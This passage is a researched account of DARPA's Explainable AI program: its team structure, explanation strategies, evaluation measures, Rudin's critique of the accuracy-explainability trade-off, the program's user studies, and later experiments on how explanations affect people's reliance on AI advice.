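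DARPA based the program's two problem areas on its two users. In *data analytics*, a system would classify events in a mixture of video, images and other data, and DARPA asked for problems where the explanation was not obvious from the video alone. In *autonomy*, a simulated vehicle would learn what to do by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. DARPA wanted explanations of high-level decisions, such as turning back, and had little interest in low-level motor control, which an operator does not manage. It also chose these areas because classification and reinforcement learning are two major branches of machine learning, and it wanted test problems general enough for several teams to share.

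### Who had to be on a team

An end user needs both a better model and a way to question it, so DARPA required each system to include an *explanation interface*. Users were supposed to be able to hold a dialog with it and ask for more detail. In his slides, Gunning specified that each development team should have a machine learning group and a group from human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies how people use computer systems. He expected 8 to 12 teams at $800,000 to $2 million each per year, and DARPA chose 11.

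Oregon State University's team, for example, planned to combine machine learning and HCI research to explain programs that had learned to play strategy games, as Gunning and Aha describe in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. The machine learning researchers trained a second network to pick out a few features behind each decision, and experts then attached readable descriptions to those features. The HCI researchers studied how people look through a game-playing program's moves. The team used a theory of how people search for information to design an interface where a test pilot could find the important decisions among thousands.

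A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, worked only on the psychology of explanation. DARPA asked it for a summary of existing theories within a year, advice to the developers and the evaluator, and eventually a computer model that could predict how effective an explanation would be. The team's first diagram ran from the explanation to the user's mental model, then to task performance and appropriate trust, and each step needed its own test because each could fail.

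### Three technical strategies

DARPA suggested three strategies for making models explainable and allowed teams to combine them or propose something else.

*Deep explanation* changes or extends a neural network so that it produces explanations along with its outputs. Gunning (2017) gives the example of a bird photograph in a later set of slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. One network recognizes a downy woodpecker, and another writes that the bird is black and white with a red spot on its crown. This suits an analyst, who can check the description against the picture. But the description can be true of the bird and still explain the classifier's decision poorly, because the classifier may have relied on the tree bark. Clancey's restatement of MYCIN's rules had the same weakness.

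*Interpretable models* are the second strategy. DARPA's example was Bayesian rule lists, a method for learning short lists of if-then rules from data, which its inventors had used to predict strokes. One of the inventors, Cynthia Rudin, later became a leading critic of the program's assumptions. A funded team at the University of Texas at Dallas worked on probabilistic models, related to decision trees, that recognized activities in cooking videos.

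The third strategy, *model induction*, treats the model as a black box and experiments on it to build a simpler approximation, as in DARPA's example, LIME. Charles River Analytics, a company in the program, went further with a pedestrian detection system. It included or removed concepts that a person would recognize, measured the effect on the output, and built a causal model that the interface presented as a story. Gunning acknowledged to AFCEA that an induced model might not match the exact algorithm inside the black box. DARPA also suggested using story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning. A plausible story could please users without helping them notice errors, so the program needed to measure the two effects separately.

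### Planning tests with people

Gunning and Aha argue that an explanation is effective only to the extent that it helps a human user, though they concede that it would be convenient to have a program compute its quality. A calculation on the model alone, such as a deletion curve, can't show how much an explanation helps a user, so DARPA planned experiments with five kinds of measure.

| Measure | What the experiment would record |
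|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Ratings of how clear and useful the explanation is |
| Mental model | Whether the user understands the system's decisions, strengths and weaknesses, and can predict what it will do |
| Task performance | Whether explanations improve the user's own decisions |
| Trust | Whether the user knows when to rely on the system and when to doubt it |
| Correctability | Whether the user can find errors and correct them |

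User satisfaction is the easiest measure to collect and the least informative, as the misplaced confidence of the data scientists in Kaur's study showed. Task performance and trust are the measures closest to what the analyst and operator need.

The experiments would compare four conditions:

1. The new system without explanations.
2. The new system with an explanation for every decision.
3. The new system with partial explanations, to find out which parts help.
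4. A control, which is a state-of-the-art system that cannot explain itself.

The two conditions without explanations separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of changing the model. Suppose that analysts sorting real alerts from false alarms get 70% right with the control, 66% with the new system without explanations, and 75% with full explanations. The explanations add nine points, but four of those only make up for a weaker model, so an experiment without the control would overstate the new system's benefit. If removing the highlights from image regions lowers the score to 74%, the highlights account for one point.

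The Naval Research Laboratory served as the independent evaluator. In the 18-month first phase, teams would choose their own test problems. In the 30-month second phase, they would work on common problems defined by the evaluator. DARPA also allowed automatic scores, which developers could use "immediately and often". It planned tests with online crowd workers perhaps monthly and more demanding human experiments once a year. These three kinds of test resemble the three levels of evaluation that Doshi-Velez and Kim described in 2017.

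The people in these tests were not necessarily military personnel. Gunning's 2016 notes refer to "surrogate users" who would perform a related task, and by November 2017 the candidate test problems included StarCraft, a driving simulator and questions about movies. If a method helps a student understand a StarCraft program better, that shows only that it might help a military operator. Some teams stayed closer to the intended audience, such as the Palo Alto Research Center, which planned to have drone operators and analysts evaluate its system. The military end user shaped the program's questions, interfaces and measures more directly than it shaped the choice of participants.

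### The chart without data

The control condition would also show whether explainable models were less accurate, which DARPA expected. Its call for proposals described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. A chart in the program's presentations placed deep learning at the top left, with high accuracy and low explainability, decision trees at the bottom right, and other techniques in between. The program aimed to make these techniques more explainable without losing much accuracy. Gunning marked the explainability axis "notional", and by 2019 he and Aha had softened the claim, writing that there "seems to be" a tension.

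*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduced the chart as an example of blind belief in a myth. Rudin pointed out that the axes had no units and the points were not based on data. She questioned whether it was fair to compare a 1984 decision tree algorithm with a 2018 deep learning model. The chart also seemed to compare algorithms on one fixed dataset, whereas analysts in practice look at their results, improve the data and try again. A model they can understand makes that easier, so interpretability can increase accuracy.

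She reports that this happened in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The records included free-text repair tickets and accounts of cables dating back to the 1890s. When the data was held fixed, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Much larger gains came from interpreting the results, correcting the data and rejecting false assumptions about it. The most accurate models were *sparse*, meaning they used few features. As with feature attribution, interpretability was most useful to people who could change something, in this case the analysts building the model.

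Her other main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model of three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if the person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, or
- someone with more than three prior offenses.

For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of both correct and mistaken predictions. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by searching for the list with the lowest value of

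share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of a rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best possible list is a hard computational problem, but CORELS solved this one in under a minute.

A short model also gives users fewer chances to make mistakes. If a clerk enters 130 factors on a form and has an independent 1% chance of getting each one wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%.

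COMPAS is a poor test of DARPA's chart, though, because experts designed it by hand and it is opaque because it is a trade secret. Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could understand it if the company published it. A more relevant point is her broader observation that standard and interpretable machine learning methods predict rearrest about equally well under many definitions of the outcome.

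Rudin also objects to explaining black boxes at all when the stakes are high. A simple approximation that matches the original model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user cannot tell which. An approximation can even match the predictions while using different features. Rudin gives the example of a model that relies on age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race, an approximation could predict the model's outputs from race, and a defendant would read that the model predicted his arrest because he was black. This is a serious problem for model induction but not for interpretable models, which DARPA was also funding. One modest remedy she proposes is to require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable alternatives are, so that the trade-off is measured.

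### What measurements of the trade-off found

For tabular data, the measurements mostly support Rudin, though interpretable models still lose some accuracy. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early comparison by Hand in which simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones, though the last few percent may matter to a hospital or a bank. In a comparison on 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, summarized in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), opaque combinations of models were more accurate than interpretable models, but the difference was limited. Newer methods may reduce it further. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that beat other interpretable models on nearly every dataset and matched the black-box models on two.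 Its success also implies that the older interpretable models were less accurate than they could have been.

Critics reply that the comparison should cover more than accuracy. Interpretable models depend on carefully prepared features, and *Explainable Machine Learning for Public Policy* (2020) argues that a fair comparison on real policy problems must count the work of preparing them and check performance on future data. Deep networks learn their own features, and the blog XAI Today describes a version of this reply in which the time saved can go into producing post-hoc explanations. Rudin accepts that interpretable models take more effort and computation, but considers this better than using a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep models sparse took significantly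 longer to train.

A better defense of DARPA is that Rudin's evidence mostly doesn't cover the problems it was working on. She claims that algorithms perform similarly when the data has meaningful features, such as age or number of arrests. DARPA's analyst was looking at video and its drone was learning from a simulator, and in both cases the raw inputs have no such meaning. Rudin agrees that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but she argues that designers can build some interpretability into those models without losing accuracy. Even so, the chart was misleading as a general rule, and *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, still presents accuracy and explainability as generally moving in opposite directions.

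Most of this dispute concerns the accuracy axis, but the explainability axis is at least as doubtful. DARPA ranked whole families of models on it without testing any users, despite its own principle that evaluating explanations requires human experiments. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested people on public policy problems. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and they did not find interpretable models more explainable than black boxes. They suggest one possible reason, which is that more information about a model can confuse people. These results undercut the chart, but they also weaken Rudin's case where the audience is an end user, because a model that an analyst could in principle follow may still not help them.

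Even where explainability and accuracy trade off, someone has to decide how much accuracy an explanation is worth. *HIVE* (2021) asked people who had just used image classifiers with visual explanations how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would switch to it. The average answer was 6.2% for low-risk uses and 10.9% for high-risk ones. These are stated preferences, and the participants may have overvalued the explanations, since their ratings of how well they understood the method fell after they saw their own scores on the task.

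## What DARPA's user studies found and what the program dropped

DARPA had made its teams responsible for showing that explanations help people. By the program's end in 2021, they had tested their systems on about 12,700 participants, according to *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of slides by Matt Turek, who by then led the program (Turek, 2021). A researcher guided about 1,900 of them, in person or by video call. The other 10,800 did a study on their own, for example on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Turek does not report how many participants were intelligence analysts or drone operators, the two kinds of users DARPA had started with.

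The program found that users preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions over systems that gave only decisions. But explanations improved people's performance only when the task was hard enough for them to help, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases.

Arithmetic partly explains that last finding. If an analyst accepts every alert from a system that is right 95 times in 100, explanations can correct at most five of every 100 decisions, but the analyst has to read all 100 explanations. Turek lists the conclusions without effect sizes, so the details have to come from the teams' own studies.

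### Explaining a program that plays strategy games

Oregon State University's team wanted users to be able to decide when to let a program play a game for them. *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team's approach changed from one study to the next. In the first, 124 people watched a program control a tank that had to choose which of four areas to attack. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the choice and then saw it. One group also saw saliency maps, another saw bars showing the rewards the program expected from each action, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither. At the end of the two-hour session, participants wrote how they thought the program worked, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

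Only the group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group. In the prediction test, reward bars helped more than saliency maps, but accuracy in every group varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group showed signs of improving over the 14 decisions. Both tests were meant to measure participants' mental models, so a team that used only one could have reached a different conclusion. In a later study with 69 participants, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues warn that traditional ways of scoring predictions can produce misleading results.

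Dodge and colleagues suspected that people could not form a coherent picture of how a program worked if the program lacked a coherent model of its game. They built another program, for a version of StarCraft II, that predicted how the game would develop and searched a tree of possible moves. Eleven students saw this tree. Eleven others used the same interface with a program that made no such predictions, so their tree had only one level. The first group made 48 statements about the program's reasoning that drew on the explanations, and the second made 20. Some of that gap may be due to the first group having more on the screen to talk about.

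The team also noticed that participants had to invent their own way of working through the explanations, so it adapted the after-action review, which the US Army had devised in the mid-1970s. A facilitator first describes the game and the program's objective. For each decision, the person assessing the program predicts what should happen, describes what did happen, explains why, and notes what to learn from it. At the end, the assessor draws lessons from all the decisions together.

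To test this review procedure, the researchers asked experienced players with no background in AI to find flaws in the program's reasoning. Everyone had the same explanations, but only some followed the procedure. Those who did filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

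Because the explanations were identical, the improvement must have come from how people used them. Dodge and colleagues did not isolate which part of the review mattered, and slowing people down may account for some of the effect. The result also fits testers better than operators, because a tester can go through a recorded game step by step before anyone deploys the program, while an operator in the middle of a mission cannot.

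### An agent with nothing to explain

Charles River Analytics wanted to give users *counterfactual explanations*, which describe what would have to have been different for a decision to change. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) began with a program that had learned to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The program looked skillful because it would move toward an enemy and turn onto a side path at the last moment. The team hoped to explain that it had turned because the enemy was there.

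Druce and colleagues' method kept producing explanations that made no sense. After a lot of debugging, they began to suspect the game-playing program it was meant to explain. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player. Each time the program's score collapsed, even when the change made the game no harder. The program had memorized good moves for the situations it usually met, which Druce and colleagues compare to an actor storming out of a room because the script says so. It therefore had no general rule about enemies for an explanation to describe.

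Some training methods produced programs that handled unfamiliar situations better. After practicing on 10,000 variants of a game called CoinRun, a program trained with one common algorithm coped with 90% of new variants, while one trained with the algorithm used for Amidar coped with 80%. But the Amidar case shows more generally that a plausible explanation can be false. Almost any viewer would have accepted the incorrect explanation that the program turned to avoid the enemy.

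For its main user study, the team moved to StarCraft II. Participants defended a base with two groups of five marines and could hand one group to an AI. The team's first attempt at such a game had failed because it was too complex to explain to a non-expert in the hour available. In the final version, Druce and colleagues planted simple faults that made the AI fail in about a third of the attacks. One fault occurred whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

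Participants had played StarCraft II for 50 to 100 hours and had firm ideas about how a game's AI behaves. Some dismissed the AI as "terrible" after seeing a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Many described the AI as if it were a person, for example as "scared of the big enemies", when it was following a simple rule such as attacking whatever was nearest.

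After a guided tutorial in which they read explanations aloud and discussed them, participants understood the AI better and scored higher with its help. They used the AI when it was likely to do well, and some moved their own marines to lure enemies away from the area that triggered the fault. Druce and colleagues found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. They do not state how many people took part. The conditions also favored explanation, because each fault was a short rule that a player could act on immediately. The Amidar program's failures did not follow such a rule.

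### Teaching radiologists by example

The nearest the published studies came to professionals doing their own work was a small project by Rutgers University and GE Healthcare. It concerned pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which Turek's slides describe as a common battlefield injury. Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, explained an AI's diagnosis of an X-ray by showing doctors four other X-rays from its training data. They chose these with a method called Bayesian Teaching, in which

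P(D | Θ) ∝ P_L(Θ | D) × P(D)

Here Θ is the AI's diagnosis and D is a set of examples. P_L(Θ | D) is the probability that a learner who sees D will reach the same diagnosis, and P(D) is a prior preference for some sets over others. In this study, every set had to include one correct positive diagnosis, one correct negative, one false alarm and one miss. The researchers randomly drew 10,000 such sets. For each set, they refitted the AI's last stage, which has only four parameters, to the four images and checked its diagnosis of the new X-ray. They then picked a set that led the refitted copy to the original diagnosis with near certainty. Because the "learner" in the formula was a copy of the AI, the examples that teach it well may not be the best ones for a radiologist.

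Seven radiology residents and one medical student first diagnosed eight X-rays themselves, half of which the AI had diagnosed wrongly. For each X-ray, they then studied the four examples and a heatmap of the AI's findings, and predicted the AI's diagnosis. They were right on six of the eight on average, compared with four by guessing. But the heatmap showed the probability of pneumothorax that the AI had computed at each point, and the AI derives its diagnosis from those same probabilities, so participants could often have inferred the diagnosis from the heatmap alone. The study also had no comparison group that predicted without explanations.

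In two more rounds, the participants saw the AI's diagnosis and decided whether to certify it for similar images.

| AI's diagnosis | Certified | Not certified | Share certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 46 | 18 | 72% |
| Wrong | 25 | 39 | 39% |

Folke and colleagues interpret the difference as appropriate trust. However, doctors who saw only the heatmap did about as well as those who also saw the examples, and neither round included a condition without explanations. The participants mostly certified the AI when they agreed with it, which a competent radiologist could do without any explanation. Folke and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small, but a larger one would not supply the missing comparison with no explanation, which DARPA's own evaluation plan had called for.

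### A driving system that takes advice

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had users explain things to the system instead, building a driving system that changed its behavior in response to advice given as written rules. A user might know that children often run into the road near a school, which the system could have missed in its training data. Turek reports that this advice improved safety, and that users' trust rose significantly more when they could give advice than when they only received explanations.

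His slides give no numbers for either effect, and a rise in trust is desirable only if the system is trustworthy. Still, being able to correct a system's errors may matter more to a driver than knowing why the car braked, though DARPA had treated correctability as extra credit.

### Plans the program gave up

In their 2021 retrospective, Gunning and colleagues describe two important departures from the program's plan. The program abandoned the common test problems of the second phase, and it never obtained the psychology team's computer model for predicting how well an explanation would work.

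Common problems were hard to set, probably because a problem chosen to be fair to all 11 teams would have suited few of them. Five teams worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both. The first-phase problems that Gunning and Aha list include robots doing daily tasks in virtual reality, posts on Twitter and Facebook, and videos of a biology laboratory. Charles River needed two attempts to find a single StarCraft game that suited its own AI, its explanations and the hour it had with each participant.

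The computer model had a deeper problem. *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), by psychology team members Hoffman, Mueller, Klein and Litman, calls the team's own step-by-step diagram of how explanations work deficient as a psychological model "for a variety of reasons". People rarely make sense of a complex system in fixed stages. They differ in curiosity, and some don't know what they need to ask. To predict an explanation's effect, a model would have to represent all this for each user, as well as the explanation itself. The diagram remained useful as a list of things to measure.

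The teams had no common problems to run, so the Naval Research Laboratory scored the quality of their study designs instead. This was a reasonable way to assess such different projects, since studies of X-rays and StarCraft both need suitable participants and a fair comparison. But a well-designed study can find that an explanation is useless, so scoring the designs could improve the evidence without establishing which team's explanations helped users most.

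### Measuring satisfaction, trust and understanding

The psychology team's measures had more influence than its model. Its *Explanation Satisfaction Scale* has seven statements that users rate from 1 to 5 after working with a system. The statements cover whether the explanation is satisfying, complete, detailed enough and useful to the user's goals, and whether the user now knows how the system works, how to use it and how accurate it is.

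Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, checked an early version of their satisfaction scale in two ways. First, 35 people at a DARPA meeting, mostly researchers or engineers but including one test pilot, judged whether each statement was essential to measuring satisfaction. Then eight students and junior researchers at the team's own institute used the scale to rate explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. Good explanations scored 42.75 on average and bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but, with so few raters, only marginally significant. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and errors, so the test showed little about well-written but wrong explanations, which are dangerous for end users.

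A satisfaction rating records how well people feel they understand. The StarCraft player who thought the AI was scared of big enemies could have agreed strongly with all seven statements. Hoffman and his coauthors acknowledged in 2023 that people can feel satisfied when their understanding is fragmentary or flawed.

Their trust scale has a similar weakness. One of its statements is that the user "can count on it to be correct all the time". Charles River's AI failed in a third of the attacks, so a good explanation of it should have lowered the score. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that explanations should increase trust only where it is justified. To know whether trust is justified, researchers have to compare it with the system's actual record. The 2023 paper also criticizes measuring trust only once, at the end, because trust changes as people see the system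 fail.

The psychology team recommends using several measures together. Researchers can ask people to predict the system's output, describe how it works in their own words or draw a diagram of it. They can also measure how well the person and the system perform together. The team suggests that 10 to 12 representative participants are enough for studying mental models in detail. If participants with better mental models also perform better, later studies can measure performance alone.

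*Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) cites an argument that neither subjective ratings nor tests of mental models predict well how a human-AI team performs. Charles River found that better mental models were associated with better teamwork, but its participants could apply what they learned directly to their moves in the game. An analyst who understands why a classifier confuses two kinds of truck may still be unable to tell them apart in a blurred video.

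The scales also don't specify a passing score. The 2023 paper points out that a 90% success rate would be poor for a surgeon who treats carpal tunnel syndrome but miraculous for one who operates on spines. The passing score depends on the use, and the paper leaves that decision to policy.

### From one end user to many

DARPA's call for proposals focused on the end user. By 2021, Turek was presenting a range of audiences, arranged on a timeline from a system's development to its use.

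| Audience | Role | Purpose of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts | Design, build and debug the system | Reveal its finer details so that they can modify it |
| Subject experts | Test and evaluate it | Reveal its finer details so that others can refine it |
| End users, such as service members and doctors | Make decisions with it | Support their decisions and justify their actions |
| Policymakers and regulators | Review it | Check that its decisions are defensible and meet the rules |

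Several of the results Turek highlighted belong in the first two rows. One is a tool that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built for security testing, which takes place before an operator sees the system. It helps find "poisoned" image classifiers, which an attacker has trained to make mistakes when a hidden trigger appears in the picture. A person using the tool could generate and test possible triggers, and did better than the automated detectors of 2020 did alone.

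Another result involved a benefit to the classifier, with no human reader. The Berkeley team's Guided Zoom began as a way to explain a classifier's decisions. It compares the parts of an image behind a decision with the evidence the classifier relied on in training, and uses the comparison to correct the decision. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

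The wider range of audiences was more realistic, since somebody has to test a drone before an operator flies it. It also made success easier to achieve, because a method that did nothing for an analyst could still count as useful if it helped an engineer.

### What outlasted the program

The 2023 paper reports that some DARPA teams adopted the measures in the program's later years, as did some researchers outside it. It also mentions a finding from this work that people may need fewer than ten cases to develop a reasonable mental model and begin to trust an AI. In Oregon State's first study, however, predictions did not improve over 14 decisions. The number of cases needed probably depends a great deal on the system.

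The program's software survived as the Explainable AI Toolkit, or XAITK. Kitware, a software company on the Berkeley team, built the first version in a one-year follow-on project. The XAITK website offers it to "users, developers, and researchers". Its package for saliency maps, xaitk-saliency, has a narrower audience. The package's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists data scientists and researchers who want to apply the algorithms, and software engineers who want to build them into larger systems.

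The Pentagon has kept paying for the XAITK toolkit as software for testing AI, a purpose that fits its audience of developers and testers. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes the toolkit's move into a program that develops such software, run by the Defense Department's Chief Digital and AI Office. In November 2024, Kitware (2024) announced a $2.2 million contract to continue work on XAITK and a second toolkit, which tests how well computer vision models withstand changes in their input. The continued funding suggests demand among testers, but it doesn't show how much the saliency maps help them. *Xaitk-Saliency* (2023) demonstrates two uses, one of which is comparing object detection models. Developers and testers usually choose between such models before an analyst receives the first alert.

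## People who decide with AI advice: what the experiments measured

An explanation is useful to an analyst handling an alert if it helps the analyst make a better decision. Many user studies measured something easier, asking people how much they trusted or liked a system or giving them a prediction test. From about 2018, some researchers in HCI and neighboring fields began to doubt that these measures could show whether people made better decisions. They ran experiments in which people made their own decisions with the AI's advice on the screen. Their main measure was task performance, which DARPA had listed as one of five things to measure.

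### Two tests of a decision

One test is whether people rely on AI advice appropriately. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) call accepting wrong advice *overreliance* and rejecting right advice *underreliance*.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) apply a second test to the overall result, which is whether a person and an AI working together are more accurate than either alone. They call this *complementary performance*. If the team is more accurate than the person but not the AI, then on accuracy alone it would be better to leave the person out.

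To see why both tests are necessary, suppose an AI gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right on 80 of them.

| | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice corrected (of 20) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, no explanations | 70 | 8 | 78 |
| Person with AI and explanations | 76 | 3 | 79 |
| AI alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Explanations raise accuracy by one point, but they also increase overreliance, with people accepting 17 of the 20 wrong answers instead of 12. Researchers who measured only accuracy would count this as a success. The gain comes entirely from people accepting more advice, which helps whenever the AI is usually right, even if the explanations are meaningless. If accepting a wrong answer does more damage than rejecting a right one, as it might in cancer screening, the explanations have made matters worse.

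In general, if the AI is right on a share *a* of the cases, and people accept a share *p* of its right answers and correct a share *q* of its wrong ones, then

team accuracy = a × p + (1 − a) × q

The team outperforms the AI alone only when people correct more of the AI's errors than they introduce. Here, people correct 8 errors and introduce 10 without explanations, and correct 3 and introduce 4 with explanations.

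Bansal and colleagues applied this test to eight earlier studies in which explanations had appeared to help. In all eight, the AI alone did better than people working with it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%.

### When the person and the AI are equally good

Those studies left little room for a team to succeed, because the AI was so much better than the people. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equal. Crowd workers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school entrance exam. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and had about 100 in each condition after screening. For the reviews, they paid an extra bonus for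 accuracy above 90%, which nobody could earn by copying the AI.

Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, while others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier, or one of the researchers picked out a convincing phrase. The team found no automatic method that could explain the logic questions, so a researcher wrote short arguments based on a test-preparation book.

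Every group with AI advice achieved complementary performance, meaning it scored higher than both the AI alone and people alone. But adding explanations did not measurably improve scores further. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words that influenced the answer.

These similar totals combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A person wrote the arguments for the logic questions in ordinary English, so poor explanations can't be the whole reason accuracy fell, and a good argument for a wrong answer is also persuasive. But on the book reviews, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those errors unaided, and they may have learned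 to rely on the AI less.

Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's two most likely answers when its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but anyone who doubted its answer still had to work out the right one, and people's overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Why prediction tests and ratings mislead

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether the easier measures would lead to the same conclusions as real decisions. They used 24 photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged, with 75% accuracy, whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. One type of explanation showed four meals that the AI had identified as similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognized.

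In the prediction test, 183 people learned each meal's true fat content and guessed what the AI would decide. In a separate experiment, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them had both the AI's advice and its explanations.

| Measure | Similar meals | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction test: correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| Prediction test: share who preferred this AI | 62% | 38% |
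| Real decisions: share who preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |
| Real decisions: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real decisions: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Accuracy on the prediction test alone would have given a designer no reason to choose one explanation over the other. Asking the people making real decisions would have led the designer to choose the ingredient lists, and users would then have missed more of the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

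They suggest that a prediction test forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can save effort by ignoring it. In a smaller study that supports this, eleven people made the same decisions in person while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction test. Having to talk probably made them pay more attention.

Explanations helped overall in the main experiment. People were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with advice alone and 74% with advice and explanations. But only 19 people saw advice without explanations, and the AI would have been right 75% of the time by itself.

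Results on a prediction test can improve while decisions get worse. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 crowd workers estimated apartment prices, mostly with a model's help. The simplest version of the model was interpretable by any reasonable standard, since it used only two features, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot. Some participants saw these weights, while others saw only the model's prices. Other groups used an eight-feature version, also with or without its weights. The two versions gave the same rounded prices for ordinary apartments, so the groups differed only in what they saw of the model.

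In the first experiment, participants guessed what price the model would predict for an apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-feature model's weights guessed its predictions most accurately, but they did not follow the model any more closely than people who had the eight-feature version without weights. On ordinary apartments, participants would have done better on average by copying the model.

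The final apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its price too high. People who saw the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who didn't, even though seeing the weight for bathrooms should have made the mistake easier to catch. The same thing happened when the researchers scaled the prices down to typical American levels.

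Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they warned some participants that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Estimates improved, and people who saw the weights no longer did significantly worse than the others.

The disadvantage was also absent from the third experiment, in which participants priced every apartment before they saw the model. This design let the researchers calculate the *weight of advice*, which is how far people move toward the model's answer:

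weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a model price of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million gives the model's advice a weight of 0.5. This measure separates people who changed their minds from people who already agreed with the model. It did not differ significantly between people who saw the two-feature model with its weights and people who saw the eight-feature model without them.

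Asking people to decide first may therefore help them catch errors, but making them think harder can also lead them to reject correct advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which techniques of this kind, such as a delay before the explanation appears, reduced people's acceptance of both wrong and right advice.

### Fraud analysts and clinicians

Crowd workers have little at stake in the price of an apartment, so a fairer test would use people whose job is to make the decision being studied. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) studied three professional fraud analysts who reviewed past payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model had given each payment a risk score, and the analysts received mostly the cases where the model was uncertain.

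*How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) had tested the same analysts and reported that explanations made their decisions more accurate. In that experiment, half of the payments were fraudulent, the analysts had to approve or decline each one, and success was measured by accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues instead used the real fraud rate of about 15%, let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague, and measured the revenue lost through wrong decisions.

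Each condition included 500 payments. Under the study's assumptions, approving a fraudulent payment of $100 costs the retailer $300, including fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. Declining a legitimate payment of $100 costs $80, because the customer may pay another way or come back later. An accuracy score counts the two errors equally.

| What the analysts saw | Seconds per decision | Accuracy | Revenue lost |
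|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 79.2 | 76.6% | 9.5% |
| Details and risk score | 51.3 | 82.2% | 8.9% |
| Score with SHAP | 67.3 | 81.9% | 9.7% |
| Score with TreeInterpreter (another attribution method) | 65.6 | 80.9% | 10.0% |
| Score with LIME | 57.7 | 83.2% | 11.6% |
| Score with randomly chosen features | 56.3 | 82.7% | 9.0% |
| Score with irrelevant features | 62.2 | 81.2% | 9.7% |

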